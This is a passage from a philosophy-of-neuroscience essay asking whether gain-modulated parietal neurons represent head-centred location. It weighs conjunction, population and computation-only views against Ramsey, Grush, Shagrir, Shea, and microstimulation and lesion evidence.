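When Andersen and colleagues say that 7a doesn't represent head-centred location explicitly, they mean that its single cells lack head-centred receptive fields. Other neuroscientists use "explicit" for anything a linear readout can recover. This definition is appealing because a single later neuron could easily read such a code. Pohl, Walker and colleagues attribute it to several researchers in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), including Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* (2019). By this second definition, the nine product units represent head-centred location explicitly, even though none has a head-centred receptive field. In units A and B, the information needed for such a field is only implicit.

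Some distinction of this kind is necessary because gain-modulated units add no information about the lamp. In the 2026 version of their paper, Pohl and colleagues cite the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that information about a feature cannot increase along a causal chain. The retinal and eye-position signals together must therefore carry at least as much information about head-centred location as the parietal neurons they drive. If carrying information were enough for representation, those two signals would already represent head-centred location. The parietal stage can still change how easily later neurons can use the information.

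Whether head-centred location is linearly decodable depends on how it is expressed. Separate retinal and eye-position neurons are enough to linearly decode the sum of retinal position and eye position, r + e, but not a bell-shaped receptive field centred on one value of that sum. This complicates Andersen and colleagues' suggestion that the brain can manage without head-centred receptive fields. If later stages need only an output that rises with head-centred position, the gain-modulated units make nothing explicit that wasn't already explicit in their inputs.

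Pohl and colleagues are sceptical of assuming in advance that neural codes are simple, because individual neurons compute nonlinear functions of their inputs and a chain of them can read very complicated codes. They accept that important features may well have linear codes, since these are convenient to read, but they think only experiments can show how complex the brain's codes are.

### Too much becomes a content

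The most serious objection to the population view is that a general basis makes almost everything linearly decodable. The nine product units support 2⁹, or 512, different yes-or-no readouts, one for each way of giving every unit a weight of 0 or 1. Only 32 of these depend on head-centred position alone. One of the others fires when r = e, that is, when the lamp is as far to the right of the line of sight as the line of sight is to the right of straight ahead. It needs three weights of 1 and six of 0, as does the readout for a lamp straight ahead of the head. Hardly anyone would say that the units represent whether r = e, yet it is just as linearly decodable as whether the lamp is straight ahead.

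More realistic populations can support fewer functions. Pouget and Sejnowski's model has 121 adjustable weights and 441 training combinations, so it can't match most arbitrary functions of those combinations, and noise rules out others. But these limits don't separate useful functions from useless ones.

One reply is to count as represented only what some later stage extracts. Pohl and colleagues distinguish between using a decoder to measure how much information a population carries and using it to model how the brain reads that population. The reply counts only decoders that succeed as models. Such a decoder should help to explain errors on individual trials. If the lamp is 10° to the right of the head and the monkey reaches to 13°, the decoder should also give 13°, unless the error arose after the readout.

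This reply removes most of the 512 candidates, but it makes content depend on connections outside the population, so cutting them would remove the content without changing the population's activity. That seems acceptable, since no one can learn the fuel level from a gauge that nothing can read. A bigger problem is that every neuron that receives input from the population computes some function of it, even if the output is of no use to the animal. The extraction therefore has to contribute to something the animal does, such as reaching accurately.

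The reply does not always support the population view either. With the step-shaped gains described earlier, a readout for a lamp at the centre of the retina needs only one unit. If content depends on the reader, that unit alone represents the lamp's retinal position for that reader. The population view would then be true only for some readouts.

A second reply counts only the input variables as contents. Eliasmith and Anderson's distinction between representation and transformation suggests this, since the population would represent retinal and eye position, and later stages would compute head-centred position from them. The resulting list is short, but it excludes head-centred position, which is the content Andersen and colleagues had in mind. It also depends on which variables we call inputs. Retinal and eye position together carry the same information as head-centred and eye position together,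 because each pair can be calculated from the other. The first pair is causally prior in vision, but the second is in hearing, because the ears supply a head-centred position. In the network of Deneve, Latham and Pouget, which has bidirectional connections, any two of the three positions can serve as inputs. The middle layer's content would then change with the source of its input, even if its activity settled into the same pattern.

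### Several contents at once

The remaining reply is to accept that one population has several contents. Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, argue that neuroscientists already do this routinely. They give an example with two neurons and two features, X and Y:

n₁ = ½X + ½Y

n₂ = ½X − ½Y

Neither firing rate reveals X or Y, but n₁ + n₂ equals X and n₁ − n₂ equals Y.

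Hacohen and Vishne's main experimental example is a 2013 study by Mante and colleagues. Two monkeys watched moving red and green dots, and a cue indicated whether to judge the motion or the colour. Most recorded prefrontal neurons responded to some mixture of motion, colour, context and the monkey's choice. But across the population, motion and colour varied along roughly perpendicular directions in a space with one axis per neuron. Hacohen and Vishne conclude that a single population state represented both.

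The two-neuron example supports the population view less than it seems to. If X is retinal position r and Y is eye position e, then n₁ is (r + e)/2, so the first neuron alone tracks head-centred position perfectly. As with mixed selectivity, the result depends on which features we consider.

The parietal case also differs from motion and colour. Hacohen and Vishne care about perpendicular directions because they allow a population to misrepresent one feature while representing another correctly. Retinal, eye and head-centred position can't vary independently. If a population's activity represents the lamp as 3° too far to the right on the retina and represents eye position correctly, it must also represent the lamp as 3° too far to the right of the head. Calling this two misrepresentations would count one mistake twice. It seems better to say that the population represents a pair of positions,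 and that the head-centred position follows from the pair.

Hacohen and Vishne also conclude that neural contents partly depend on researchers' interests. They start from the idea that representing X means representing only X. For example, a state that represents "red or moving left" is correct when a green dot moves left, so it does not represent "red". They compare representation to legal marriage in places that allow only one spouse. Someone can have two legal spouses at once only relative to two different countries. Likewise, a population state can have two contents only relative to two different functions or effects. But they argue that both functions occur together in nature, and only a researcher can focus on one and ignore the other.

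This last step is doubtful. If one later stage uses a population to move the eyes and another uses it to move the hand, the population can have one content for the first stage and another for the second, just as a lamp can be to the left of the door and to the right of the window. The population would have both contents regardless of which one researchers chose to study.

We can also divide the population's activity into several vehicles. Pohl and colleagues suggest that when a population really represents two features, different aspects of its response represent them. In V1, the overall level of activity depends on an image's contrast, while the relative activity of differently tuned neurons indicates an edge's orientation at any contrast. Units A and B work similarly, because their ratio gives the retinal position at any gain. In the two-neuron example, the vehicles would be the sum and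 difference of the two rates.

Such vehicles need not be separate pieces of brain. Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, criticises the assumption that each content in an algorithm must have its own physical part. He thinks some populations, particularly in prefrontal cortex, carry their contents in patterns of activity across the whole population. He is still a realist about vehicles, and distinguishes them by the different effects that task features have on those patterns. The basis-function model has both arrangements, with separate populations for its retinal and eye-position inputs and a shared one in between. But the shared population's activity has as many possible aspects as there are decoders, so identifying vehicles with aspects doesn't answer the objection unless we also ask which aspects later stages use.

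### Four measures of representation

Pohl and colleagues propose four dimensions for organising evidence that a neural response represents a feature. They don't offer them as a philosophical definition of representation. Three measure information, using entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits:

- Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes.
- Specificity is the share of the response's variability that the feature explains.
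- Invariance to a second feature is high when that feature explains little of the response's remaining variability once the first is fixed.

The fourth, functionality, requires that later processes use the information.

The nine product units allow an exact calculation of the first three. If the nine combinations are equally likely, the units' activity has an entropy of 3.17 bits and head-centred position has an entropy of 2.20 bits. The activity completely determines head-centred position, so the activity has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 2.20/3.17, or 0.69. The single unit in the table is the one for a lamp whose image falls at the centre of the retina when the eyes are straight ahead.

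| Response | Feature | Sensitivity | Specificity | Invariance to eye position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine units | Retinal position | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| All nine units | Head-centred position | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| All nine units | Retinal and eye position together | 1 | 1 | Not applicable |
| One unit | Head-centred position | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Weighted sum equal to r + e | Head-centred position | 1 | 1 | 1 |

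The last invariance score assumes a trace of noise in the sum, since the formula would otherwise divide zero by zero.

As a whole, the population is fully sensitive to head-centred position but only partly specific to it, and not at all invariant to eye position. It best represents the retinal and eye positions together. The weighted sum best represents head-centred position, which suggests that one aspect of the population's activity, not the whole pattern, has head-centred content.

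However, these measures don't rule out the conjunction view. For the yes-or-no feature "the lamp is at the centre of the retina and the eyes are straight ahead", the single unit has a sensitivity and specificity of 1. Pohl and colleagues reach a similar result for a response that occurs when exactly one of two conditions holds. That response carries no information about either condition alone, and they conclude that it represents the combination. The graded units of the realistic model would score lower, because many combinations of retinal position and eye position produce the same firing rate.

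Separate sets of retinal and eye-position units would also get exactly the same scores as the nine product units, because their joint activity distinguishes the same nine cases. The three information measures therefore can't detect the change of format that makes gain modulation useful. Detecting it requires either a restriction on the decoder or evidence about how the units' activity is used.

Recorded parietal neurons should be less specific to location than this example suggests, because their activity also depends on what the monkey intends to do. Andersen and Buneo describe an experiment in which monkeys remembered a target and planned either a reach or an eye movement to the same place. During the delay, 68% of the neurons were significantly active for one plan but not the other. Pohl and colleagues don't consider such task dependence strong evidence against representation, since the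 brain may represent a feature only when it needs to.

Whether a representation is functional is a causal question, so testing it calls for interventions on the neurons, and the effects must bear on the feature in question. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment in which electrical stimulation of LIP changed how quickly monkeys reported a direction of motion. They take this as evidence that LIP is functional as a representation of the strength of evidence about motion, which is a different feature from the lamp's position relative to the head.

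## The view that the units compute without representing

Gain-modulated units might represent nothing, either singly or as a population. The retinal and eye-position inputs may represent positions, and so may a head-centred output, but the units in between only have to convert the inputs into the output. Similarly, a cog inside Egan's adding machine need not correspond to any number.

### What a representation has to do

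The main source of this view is William Ramsey's 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*. *Representation Re-construed* quotes Ramsey's claim that in many theories of the mind "the structures and states called representations are actually doing something else". His job description challenge is to say what a state does within a system that makes it a representation and not merely a cause. A review of the book, also titled *Representation reconsidered*, points out that explaining what fixes a state's content is not enough to meet the challenge. We could agree that a unit's content, if it had any, would be "the lamp is at the centre of the retina and the eyes point right", and still not know whether the unit's job is to represent anything.

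Ramsey accepts two such jobs. The inputs and outputs of a subsystem do the first. *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation* describes how researchers divide a complex system into subsystems that perform different stages of a task, and interpret the inputs and outputs of each. A subsystem multiplies only if it receives something that stands for two numbers and produces something that stands for their product. Models such as maps do the second job. The parts of a map stand for parts of a town, and a traveller can consult the map instead of the town.

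Ramsey rejects the idea that a state represents a condition just because it responds reliably to that condition and passes on an effect. He calls such a state a receptor. *Metaphor and Truth* (Tonneau, 2011) lists causal mediation among the things Ramsey thinks people mistake for representation. For example, the tension in a bicycle's brake cable rises with the force of the rider's grip, so it carries information about the grip. The manufacturer fitted the cable for that reason, and its tension controls how hard the pads press on the wheel. The cable therefore comes close to meeting the information-and-use criteria behind the conjunction view, but calling its tension a representation of the grip adds nothing to the mechanical explanation.

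Ramsey thinks that theories based on artificial neural networks mostly rely on the receptor notion, for example when they describe a hidden unit as a detector of some feature. They also use a "tacit" notion, on which a network stores information across its weights without any particular part standing for any particular item. He doesn't think either notion describes a representational job. If he is right, a hidden unit in the Zipser–Andersen network doesn't become a representation by responding most strongly to some combination of retinal and eye position.

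### The challenge applied to a gain-modulated unit

For a single unit, the case against representation needs four premises:

1. A state is a representation only if it has a representational job in its system.
2. Responding reliably to a condition and affecting later states is not such a job.
3. A gain-modulated unit responds to retinal and eye-position signals and affects later units.
4. It has no other job that would make it a representation.

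The first premise is fairly uncontroversial among philosophers who discuss the challenge. Ward (2026), for instance, treats having the right functional role as both necessary and sufficient for representation. The dispute is over which roles qualify. The third premise describes the recordings and models, though it is harder to establish how a recorded neuron affects later neurons than how it responds to a light.

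One could resist the second premise by objecting that a brake cable has only one effect, whereas in Pouget and Sejnowski's model the same unit helps to guide both the eyes and the hand. Ward argues that a directive state, which specifies what to bring about instead of how things are, is a representation only if it can help to produce an outcome through different behaviours. A lasting intention to touch the lamp might qualify, because the arm can reach the lamp along many paths. A gain-modulated unit is a worse candidate, because its firing changes whenever the eyes move, even if the monkey's aim stays the same. The unit is flexible in that it serves several outcomes, but a car's drive belt does that too.

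The fourth premise is the most open to challenge. If we treat the whole conversion as one task, its inputs are the retinal and eye-position signals, its output is the head-centred position, and the gain-modulated units are neither. But if we divide the conversion into two steps, multiplication and then a weighted sum, the units' activity is the output of the first step and the input to the second, which looks like a job that Ramsey accepts. We could treat the intermediate states of almost any process this way, though. The brake cable, for example, is the output of the lever and the input to the pads. So we need a way to tell when the result of a step stands for something.

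### Matching an algorithm and standing for something

In 2001 the philosopher Rick Grush raised a related problem for computational neuroscience: what makes the brain a system that computes, and not just one whose behaviour can be computed? A computer can simulate the solar system, but the planets don't compute their orbits. According to *On Facing up to the Semantic Challenge*, a response to Grush, neuroscientists had often relied on a definition under which a system computes a function f whenever its inputs map to x, its outputs map to y, and f(x) = y. The solar system easily meets this condition.

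Grush distinguishes two ways a physical state can correspond to something. In what he calls a-semantics, a system's states match the steps of an algorithm. In e-semantics, they match variables in the environment, and the system uses them to stand in for those variables. Grush thinks that only e-semantics is real semantics, and that neuroscience needs a principled account of which states have it.

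Information alone won't provide such an account. NeuWrite West's *What does it mean to represent?*, which explains Grush's argument alongside the Zipser–Andersen study, gives the example of pressure-sensitive cells in an animal's feet. These cells fire more when the animal is heavier, so they carry information about how much it has eaten recently, but it would be odd to say that they represent its meals. *On Facing up to the Semantic Challenge* objects to e-semantics on the different ground that some of what the brain represents has no counterpart in the outside world. Brown things, for example, may have no physical property in common apart from their effect on creatures with colour vision. This objection has less force here, because the positions of lamps and eyes are ordinary physical quantities.

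The product of a retinal factor and a gain matches a step in an algorithm, so a gain-modulated unit has a-semantics. It is less clear whether the unit also has e-semantics, though Grush does not seem to have denied it. His remark that a computational account is no more than a computer simulation concerns a model of a bullfrog ganglion cell. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, reports that Grush analyses the Zipser–Andersen study under both interpretations and emphasises the relations between them. Someone who thinks parietal units compute without representing can therefore use Grush's distinction, but it would be wrong to count him as a supporter of that view.

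Grush's later work gives some parietal neurons a clearly representational role. In *Space, time and objects*, he discusses an experiment in which Duhamel, Colby and Goldberg recorded neurons just before an eye movement. If the movement was going to bring a stimulus into a neuron's receptive field, the neuron began firing after the brain issued the command but before the eyes moved. The neuron stayed silent if the same movement was going to bring nothing into the field, so the command alone can't explain the firing. Grush takes the activity to be a prediction of what the retina is about to receive. A full set of such neurons would form an emulator, an internal model that a system can run ahead of the thing it models.

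This is much closer to what a map does, because the activity stands in for a stimulus that has not yet arrived. A sceptic could reply that the neuron is only a receptor for a different combination of inputs, a stimulus at a second place on the retina and a command to move the eyes. But even if Grush's interpretation is right, these neurons are part of a model because their activity anticipates a stimulus. The argument therefore does not show that a neuron is part of a model if its response to a present stimulus merely grows or shrinks with eye position.

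### Partial products and series terms

Ordinary arithmetic has intermediate results of two quite different kinds. Suppose a shop has 36 crates of 23 bottles, and a clerk works out the total by long multiplication:

23 × 6 = 138

23 × 30 = 690

138 + 690 = 828

The clerk wants only the total, but the partial products also mean something in the problem, since 138 is the number of bottles in six crates and 690 is the number in the other thirty. If he writes 148 instead of 138, he is wrong about the number of bottles in six crates, and anyone can check this by counting the bottles.

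Now suppose that a kite is flying on a straight 100-metre string, at an angle x of 0.5 radians (about 29°) above the ground. Its height is 100 × sin x, which a calculator can find from a series:

height = 100 × (x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …)

The first three terms are 50, −2.08 and 0.03 metres, which add up to 47.94 metres, the correct height to the nearest centimetre. The first term happens to be the length of the arc the kite would trace if it swung up from the ground on a tight string. But the cubic term, −2.08 metres, doesn't correspond to anything about the kite, and is included because it helps make the total correct.

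A slightly different formula, 100 × (0.998x − 0.1565x³), gives the height to within about 10 centimetres at any angle up to 1 radian, or 57°. At 0.5 radians its cubic term is −1.96 metres instead of −2.08, but neither value is a mistake about the kite. A calculator that failed to follow its formula could get the term wrong, but only relative to the algorithm. In Grush's terms, the cubic term has a-semantics, and the partial product has e-semantics as well.

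The cubic term nevertheless carries perfect information about the kite, since every angle in this range gives a different value. It also varies systematically with the angle and contributes to a useful result. By these measures it does better than a gain-modulated unit, whose firing rate could result from many combinations of retinal and eye position. So either the term represents the angle indirectly, or carrying information and being useful are not enough for representation.

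*A Model of Spatial Representations in Parietal Cortex Explains Hemineglect*, by Pouget and Sejnowski, describes parietal neurons as computing basis functions of their sensory inputs, which suggests that the neurons are like terms in a series. Mathematicians choose basis functions for the sums they can produce, and they have some freedom in the choice. Pouget and Sejnowski likewise got the same results when they replaced sigmoid gains with gains that were linear above a threshold.

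The step-shaped gains in the nine-case example show that a unit's contribution may have little to do with the answer. With the lamp at 10° on the retina, the output for "straight ahead of the head" depends on the units u(10, −10), which is active at all three eye positions, and u(10, 0), which is active when the eyes are at 0° or 10°.

| Eye position | Contribution of u(10, −10) | Contribution of u(10, 0) | Output |
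|---|---|---|---|
| −10° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0° | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 10° | 1 | −1 | 0 |

When the eyes are at 0° or 10°, the lamp is not straight ahead, but u(10, −10) still adds 1 to the output. The other unit serves to cancel that 1, so the 1 does not falsely represent the lamp as straight ahead. For this output, the two units behave like terms in a series, and their contributions make sense only as parts of a sum.

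The same unit can be like a partial product for a different output. A later stage that detects whether the lamp is at 10° on the retina can use u(10, −10) alone, and the unit's activity then corresponds to a fact about the lamp. The single-angle units resemble partial products even for the head-centred output, since each corresponds to one of the nine cases and needs no correction from other units. Most recorded gain fields are broad and graded, so they are more like series terms, at least when the output is a narrow head-centred field. But whether a unit is more like a partial product or a series term also depends on the later stage, so it can't be determined from the shape of the gain field alone.

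### Does computing require content?

Shagrir rejects the idea that content and computation can be separated. His main example is the Zipser–Andersen network, which he approaches through Shadmehr and Wise's textbook on reaching. He notes that neuroscientists describe the conversion to head-centred position in terms of content from the start. He calls it a semantic task, and asks why a process sensitive only to electrical and chemical properties should end in a state that carries information about the target's position and not, say, its colour.

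He answers that the mathematical relations between the neural states correspond to mathematical relations between the things they represent. He illustrates this with an imaginary cell that detects brown cows. It has two input channels, one for brown things and one for cows, and each carries between 50 and 100 millivolts when its object is present and less than 50 otherwise. The cell's output is above 50 millivolts only when both inputs are, so the cell acts as an AND gate. AND corresponds to the overlap between the set of brown things and the set of cows, which is why the output carries information about brown cows.

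Suppose the same cell's output is below 25 millivolts when both inputs are below 25, above 50 when there is a brown cow, and between 25 and 50 in all other cases. If we count everything above 25 as "on", the cell is also an OR gate. The electrical activity is the same under both descriptions, so it doesn't determine which function the cell computes as a brown-cow detector. Shagrir thinks content determines it, because the 50-millivolt boundary is the one that separates the presence of brown things and cows from their absence.

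If this is right, it is a problem for anyone who says that the units compute but nothing has content. Shagrir quotes one defender of that view, Gualtiero Piccinini, who holds that we can identify a computer's states and explain its behaviour without giving those states any content. Shagrir replies that physicists also describe systems mathematically, and nobody calls those systems computers for that reason.

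But the brown-cow example doesn't show that every state involved in a computation has a content. The contents that favour AND over OR belong to the inputs and the output. If the cell added its inputs and then applied a threshold, we could know that it computes AND without assigning a content to the sum. Someone who denies content only to the intermediate units can therefore accept Shagrir's argument.

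Shagrir does give the intermediate units a content, however. He writes the activity of a hidden unit in the form

activity = (k·e + b) × exp(−|r − rᵢ|² / 2σ²)

where k and b set the gain. The e in the formula corresponds to the orientation of the eyes, and r − rᵢ corresponds roughly to the distance on the retina between the stimulus and the centre of the receptive field. Shagrir says that we need these correspondences to explain why the unit carries combined information about the eyes and the stimulus.

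The correspondences are real, but they hold for the parts of the formula, and the unit sends on only their product. That product doesn't correspond to any relation between the lamp and the eyes in the way that AND corresponds to an overlap of sets, or r + e to the lamp's direction from the head. By Shagrir's own standard, then, the case for content is stronger for the network's input and output units than for the units between them. He also allows that "information" and "representation" may mean little more in neuroscience than that a cell responds to a stimulus. If so, Ramsey could accept everything Shagrir says about parietal neurons and still classify them as receptors.

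### Content that explains success

The philosopher Nicholas Shea offers a more demanding account of how internal states get their content. He starts from the outcomes that a system produces across varied circumstances because a process such as natural selection or learning has stabilised them. An internal state gets its content from a relation to the world, such as a correlation, that helps explain how the system achieves those outcomes. The explanation has to be in terms of the steps the system actually performs.

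On this view, content explains something that a purely causal description leaves out. A complete list of firing rates and connection strengths might predict every movement of a monkey's arm, but it would not by itself explain why the hand keeps reaching the lamp when the monkey looks in different directions, because the lamp isn't on the list. To explain that, we also need to say that some brain state corresponds to the lamp's location. Egan, by contrast, treats such content as only an explanatory gloss on the computation.

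On Shea's account, a head-centred output would clearly have content, because its correspondence with the lamp's direction explains why reaches succeed. The retinal and eye-position signals would too. There are two ways to explain what gain-modulated units contribute. One is to cite each unit's correlation with combinations of retinal and eye position, and show how the weighted sum exploits all these correlations together. The other is to say only that the units provide a rich enough set of functions for the sum to approximate the right output.

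The shorter explanation may be enough to show why a network of this general type can do the conversion, but it can't show why a particular network succeeds with its particular weights. If we swapped two units with different tuning and kept the outgoing weights in place, the output would usually become less accurate, so each unit's tuning matters to the explanation. The same is true of the series, though. Swapping the coefficients of x³ and x⁵ would make the calculated height wrong, and we couldn't explain why without mentioning how each term depends on the angle. A supporter of Shea's account could accept that the cubic term represents a function of the angle. Otherwise they need a reason to give content to the unit and not to the term. The most promising reason is that some later stage uses the unit's activity for more than its contribution to a sum.

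### Would any state keep its content?

A common worry about Ramsey's argument is that it proves too much. Every neuron responds to some signals and sends others, so if this makes a neuron a mere relay, nothing in the brain represents anything. That would include even the cells that were supposed to provide the input, since a retinal neuron taken alone is a clear example of a receptor.

Ramsey can reply that a retinal neuron's activity counts as a representation because it is an input to a task we can only describe in terms of positions, such as finding the lamp's direction from the head, and not just because light causes the neuron to fire. But this reply makes content depend on where one task ends and the next begins. Someone studying only area 7a would treat its activity as an output, while someone studying only the premotor cortex would treat the same activity as an input. If every such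 boundary created representations, no unit would lack content, and the view would make no difference.

A more reasonable rule is that a stage has represented something when it finishes a part of the task whose result we can state in terms of the lamp and the body. Suppose the lamp is at −5° on the retina, the eyes point 15° to the right in the head, and the head is turned 20° to the right on the trunk. One way to find the lamp's direction from the trunk is to calculate the head-centred position first:

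−5° + 15° = 10°

10° + 20° = 30°

A state that held the 10° would be an intermediate step in the computation, as gain-modulated units are. It would still represent the lamp's direction from the head, just as 138 is the number of bottles in six crates. Being intermediate therefore doesn't stop a state from representing, so the view that gain-modulated units don't represent should rest on what kind of intermediate state they are. That version of the view still allows many other internal states to represent.

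An organism can still perceive where things are if some of its neurons lack content. Grush's *Skill theory v2.0* defends the view that perception has spatial content because of certain connections between an organism's sensory input and its behaviour. On this account, the monkey can see the lamp as being to its right because of how the whole system works, whether or not any single unit has content.

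Ramsey would not mind if the argument removed more content than expected. In *Must cognition be representational?*, Ramsey (2017) argues against defining cognition as something that involves representation, because such a definition restricts theories for no good reason and encourages people to weaken the notion of representation until everything qualifies. It also makes the claim that minds use representations true by definition, when evidence ought to be able to refute it. This seems right, so "then nothing would represent" is not in itself an objection. Someone who raises it has to show that an explanation without representations leaves something out.

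### Doing without coordinate transformations

All the views so far assume that the brain converts positions from one reference frame to another. Glennerster and Stazicker, in *Perception and action without 3D coordinate frames*, doubt that it generally does. They deny that perception usually places everything visible in a single three-dimensional frame centred on the observer's head or body, or on the world. They also see no convincing evidence that any part of the cortex is organised in such a frame, in the way that the primary visual cortex is organised around the direction of gaze.

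In Glennerster and Stazicker's alternative, the brain compares its current state with a long list of stored contexts. The current state is a list of n firing rates, which includes sensory signals and "motivational" ones about the task. Each stored context is a list of n connection strengths. For each context, the brain multiplies the firing rates by the corresponding strengths and adds up the products. It then selects the context with the highest total. That context is associated with an output, usually a movement, which changes the sensory input and starts the process again. Glennerster and Stazicker take the idea from theories of the cerebellum from around 1970.

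This procedure can solve the nine-case problem. Suppose three input cells signal retinal positions of −10°, 0° and 10°, and three more signal eye positions of −10°, 0° and 10°. Each of the nine stored contexts has connections of strength 1 from one retinal cell and one eye-position cell. When the lamp is at 10° on the retina and the eyes are at −10°, the matching context scores 2 and every other context scores 1 or 0. If the contexts for (10°, −10°), (0°, 0°) and (−10°, 10°) all lead to a reach straight ahead, the hand goes to the right place even though no cell has signalled the lamp's head-centred position.

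But selecting the highest total makes each stored context respond only when its own retinal and eye positions occur together. The nine contexts therefore act as the nine product units, and the table of movements acts as the readout weights. In this small example, the two theories agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether there is any reason to say that it transforms coordinates. Glennerster and Stazicker acknowledge that the matching process is compatible with three-dimensional frames, so they present their denial of such frames as a separate claim.

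Their evidence for that claim comes partly from judgements of distance. In an experiment in Glennerster's laboratory, people in an expanding virtual scene compared the distances of pairs of objects. Their answers were highly repeatable but inconsistent with one another. In one pattern, they judged A further than B and B further than D, which puts A beyond D, but they also judged A nearer than C and C nearer than D, which puts A in front of D. No single set of distances fits all four comparisons, so the people can't have been reading their answers from one consistent three-dimensional layout.

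This is good evidence against a single layout that serves every judgement, but it has less bearing on gain fields. A brain could convert a lamp's direction from eye-centred to head-centred coordinates for a particular reach and still have no consistent map of distances. Glennerster and Stazicker allow that the brain may construct a frame for some very specific tasks. They also say it is unresolved how the brain could carry out the transformations that a theory of three-dimensional frames requires. The basis-function model at least shows one way neurons could convert directions.

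Glennerster and Stazicker explain people's judgements by a system of representations, but one without three-dimensional frames. If they are right, the population view loses its most obvious candidate for what the population represents, which is head-centred position. The view that the units only compute loses the output that the computation was supposed to be for. The conjunction view does rather better, since a stored context is itself a combination of conditions. The motivational signals would also fit Andersen and Mountcastle's finding that the effect of gaze largely disappears when a monkey has no task, but so would an effect of attention.

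Glennerster and Stazicker would count it as strong evidence against their view if researchers found a brain area laid out in head-centred or world-centred coordinates in the way that the primary visual cortex is laid out in eye-centred ones, especially if the area derived its layout from the visual cortex. The premotor cells whose visual fields stay attached to the face fall well short of being such an area, because they cover only the space near the animal's skin.

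## How later stages use the units' activity

Each of the three views implies something about how later neurons use the units' activity. If a unit represents a conjunction of conditions, later neurons should be able to use that conjunction, and extra firing in the unit should push behaviour towards whatever suits it. If only the population represents, later neurons should take weighted sums over many units, and the effect of extra firing in one unit should depend on its weights. The no-representation view also implies weighted sums, so evidence about readouts mainly tests the conjunction view. Such evidence also matters to the population view, because it is hard to limit what a population represents without considering what is used downstream.

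### Head-centred cells as readers

If the basis-function account is right, some cells downstream of the gain-modulated ones should have head-centred receptive fields, like the premotor cells whose visual fields move with the face. Pouget and Sejnowski also cite preliminary recordings by Colby and Duhamel from the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), in the same fold of cortex as LIP, where some cells respond to both touch and vision and seem to have head-centred visual fields. Outside VIP, Pouget and Sejnowski count only a few such cells, citing a 1993 study by Galletti, Battaglini and Fattori. Those cells were further back, near the border with the occipital lobe, in what is now called area V6A. *Distributions of Visual Receptive Fields from Retinotopic to Craniotopic Coordinates*, based on recordings from three monkeys, describes fields in LIP and the frontal eye field that range from eye-centred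 to head-centred.

The known connections fit the account only in outline. Pouget and Sejnowski (1997), in *Lesion in a Basis Function Model of Parietal Cortex*, point out that area 7a projects to the superior colliculus, where visual receptive fields are eye-centred, and through VIP to the premotor cortex, where some are head-centred. These two targets match the two readouts in their model. But a projection between areas doesn't show which cells connect to which, or whether one cell excites or inhibits another.

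Those details would bear on the conjunction view. A head-centred cell could get its receptive field by adding up single-angle units that each fire only when the lamp is at the cell's preferred location, in which case it would depend on each unit's conjunction. With the step-shaped gains described earlier, it would instead depend on a sum in which some units cancel others. Until we know the connections, head-centred cells are consistent with all three views. They could also arise another way, for instance if receptive fields moved a little further from the eye-centred frame at each stage.

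### Electrical stimulation

Current from an electrode makes nearby neurons fire even without a visual stimulus. The resulting saccade should have the same size and direction from every starting eye position if those neurons represent a retinal position, but should end at the same eye position if they represent a position relative to the head. Thier and Andersen (1996), in *Electrical microstimulation suggests two different forms of representation of head-centered space*, applied this test in two monkeys. They stimulated with the eyes starting from nine positions, and a burst of current lasting a tenth of a second moved the eyes at 74 sites in the fold that contains LIP.

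Most sites gave neither result. In LIP, the saccade's direction stayed about the same but its size changed, usually shrinking the further the eyes already pointed in that direction at the start. A site's largest saccade was on average 7.2 times its smallest, with wide variation between sites. In a narrow strip on the floor of the fold, which is part of VIP by one definition, the direction also changed and often reversed, so that the eyes moved toward the same region relative to the head wherever they started. Stimulating the strip also moved the shoulders, arms, face, ears or head.

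Thier and Andersen suggest that the strip gets its head-centred goals by pooling LIP sites that have different preferred directions. In one dimension, suppose one site produces a rightward saccade of 10 − 0.5e degrees and another a leftward saccade of 10 + 0.5e degrees, where e is the starting eye position. If a later site adds the two equally, the saccade is

(10 − 0.5e) − (10 + 0.5e) = −e

and the eyes always finish straight ahead. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, it is

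1.5(10 − 0.5e) − 0.5(10 + 0.5e) = 10 − e

and they always finish 10° to the right. The fixed goal comes from the sum, since neither site has one of its own.

The recorded convergence was much weaker than in this example. Thier and Andersen measured how much the horizontal and vertical parts of the saccade changed for each degree of change in starting position, and added the two figures. Saccades that always ended at a single point would score −2, and saccades unaffected by eye position would score 0. The strip averaged −0.435 and the other sites −0.171. At −0.435, eyes that started 20° apart would still be about 16° apart after the saccade. The responses to longer stimulation look more like movements to a goal. When the current lasted half a second at strip sites, the eyes mostly slowed to a drift once they reached the goal region, while LIP sites typically produced a series of ever smaller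 saccades.

Thier and Andersen doubt that the eye muscles explain why eye position matters, even though turning the eyes back towards the centre takes less effort than turning them further out. Some sites showed a different pattern, and at 9 of the 10 sites they examined closely, triggering a saccade took less current from the eye positions that gave larger saccades.

A more serious rival explanation is that the monkeys' heads were fixed in most of the tests. Thier and Andersen (1998), in *Electrical Microstimulation Distinguishes Distinct Saccade-Related Areas in the Posterior Parietal Cortex*, describe earlier work on the superior colliculus of cats in which saccades seemed to converge on a goal when the head was fixed, but turned out to be part of a constant gaze shift when it was free. In one monkey whose head could turn from side to side, stimulating four sites in the strip did not produce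 a constant shift. However, *Motor-Related Signals in the Intraparietal Cortex Encode Locations in a Hybrid* cites a 2007 study by Constantin and colleagues in which stimulation with the head free produced saccades of constant size and direction relative to the eye.

If the dependence on eye position is real, it counts against a simple form of the conjunction view. On that view, the current makes neurons fire as if the lamp were at one retinal place and the eyes in one position, so it should produce one fixed saccade. A defender can reply that the current also acts through the neurons' inputs, so the eyes' actual position still scales the response, as it does for a light. As with the stimulation of MT, the current also excites many neurons at once. Thier and Andersen cite estimates that it excites neurons within a radius of about half a millimetre. They could not move the eyes at all by stimulating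 area 7a.

### Silencing parietal areas

Li and colleagues (1999) injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons for some hours, into LIP in two monkeys. The monkeys' saccades to remembered targets on the side opposite the injection then fell short.

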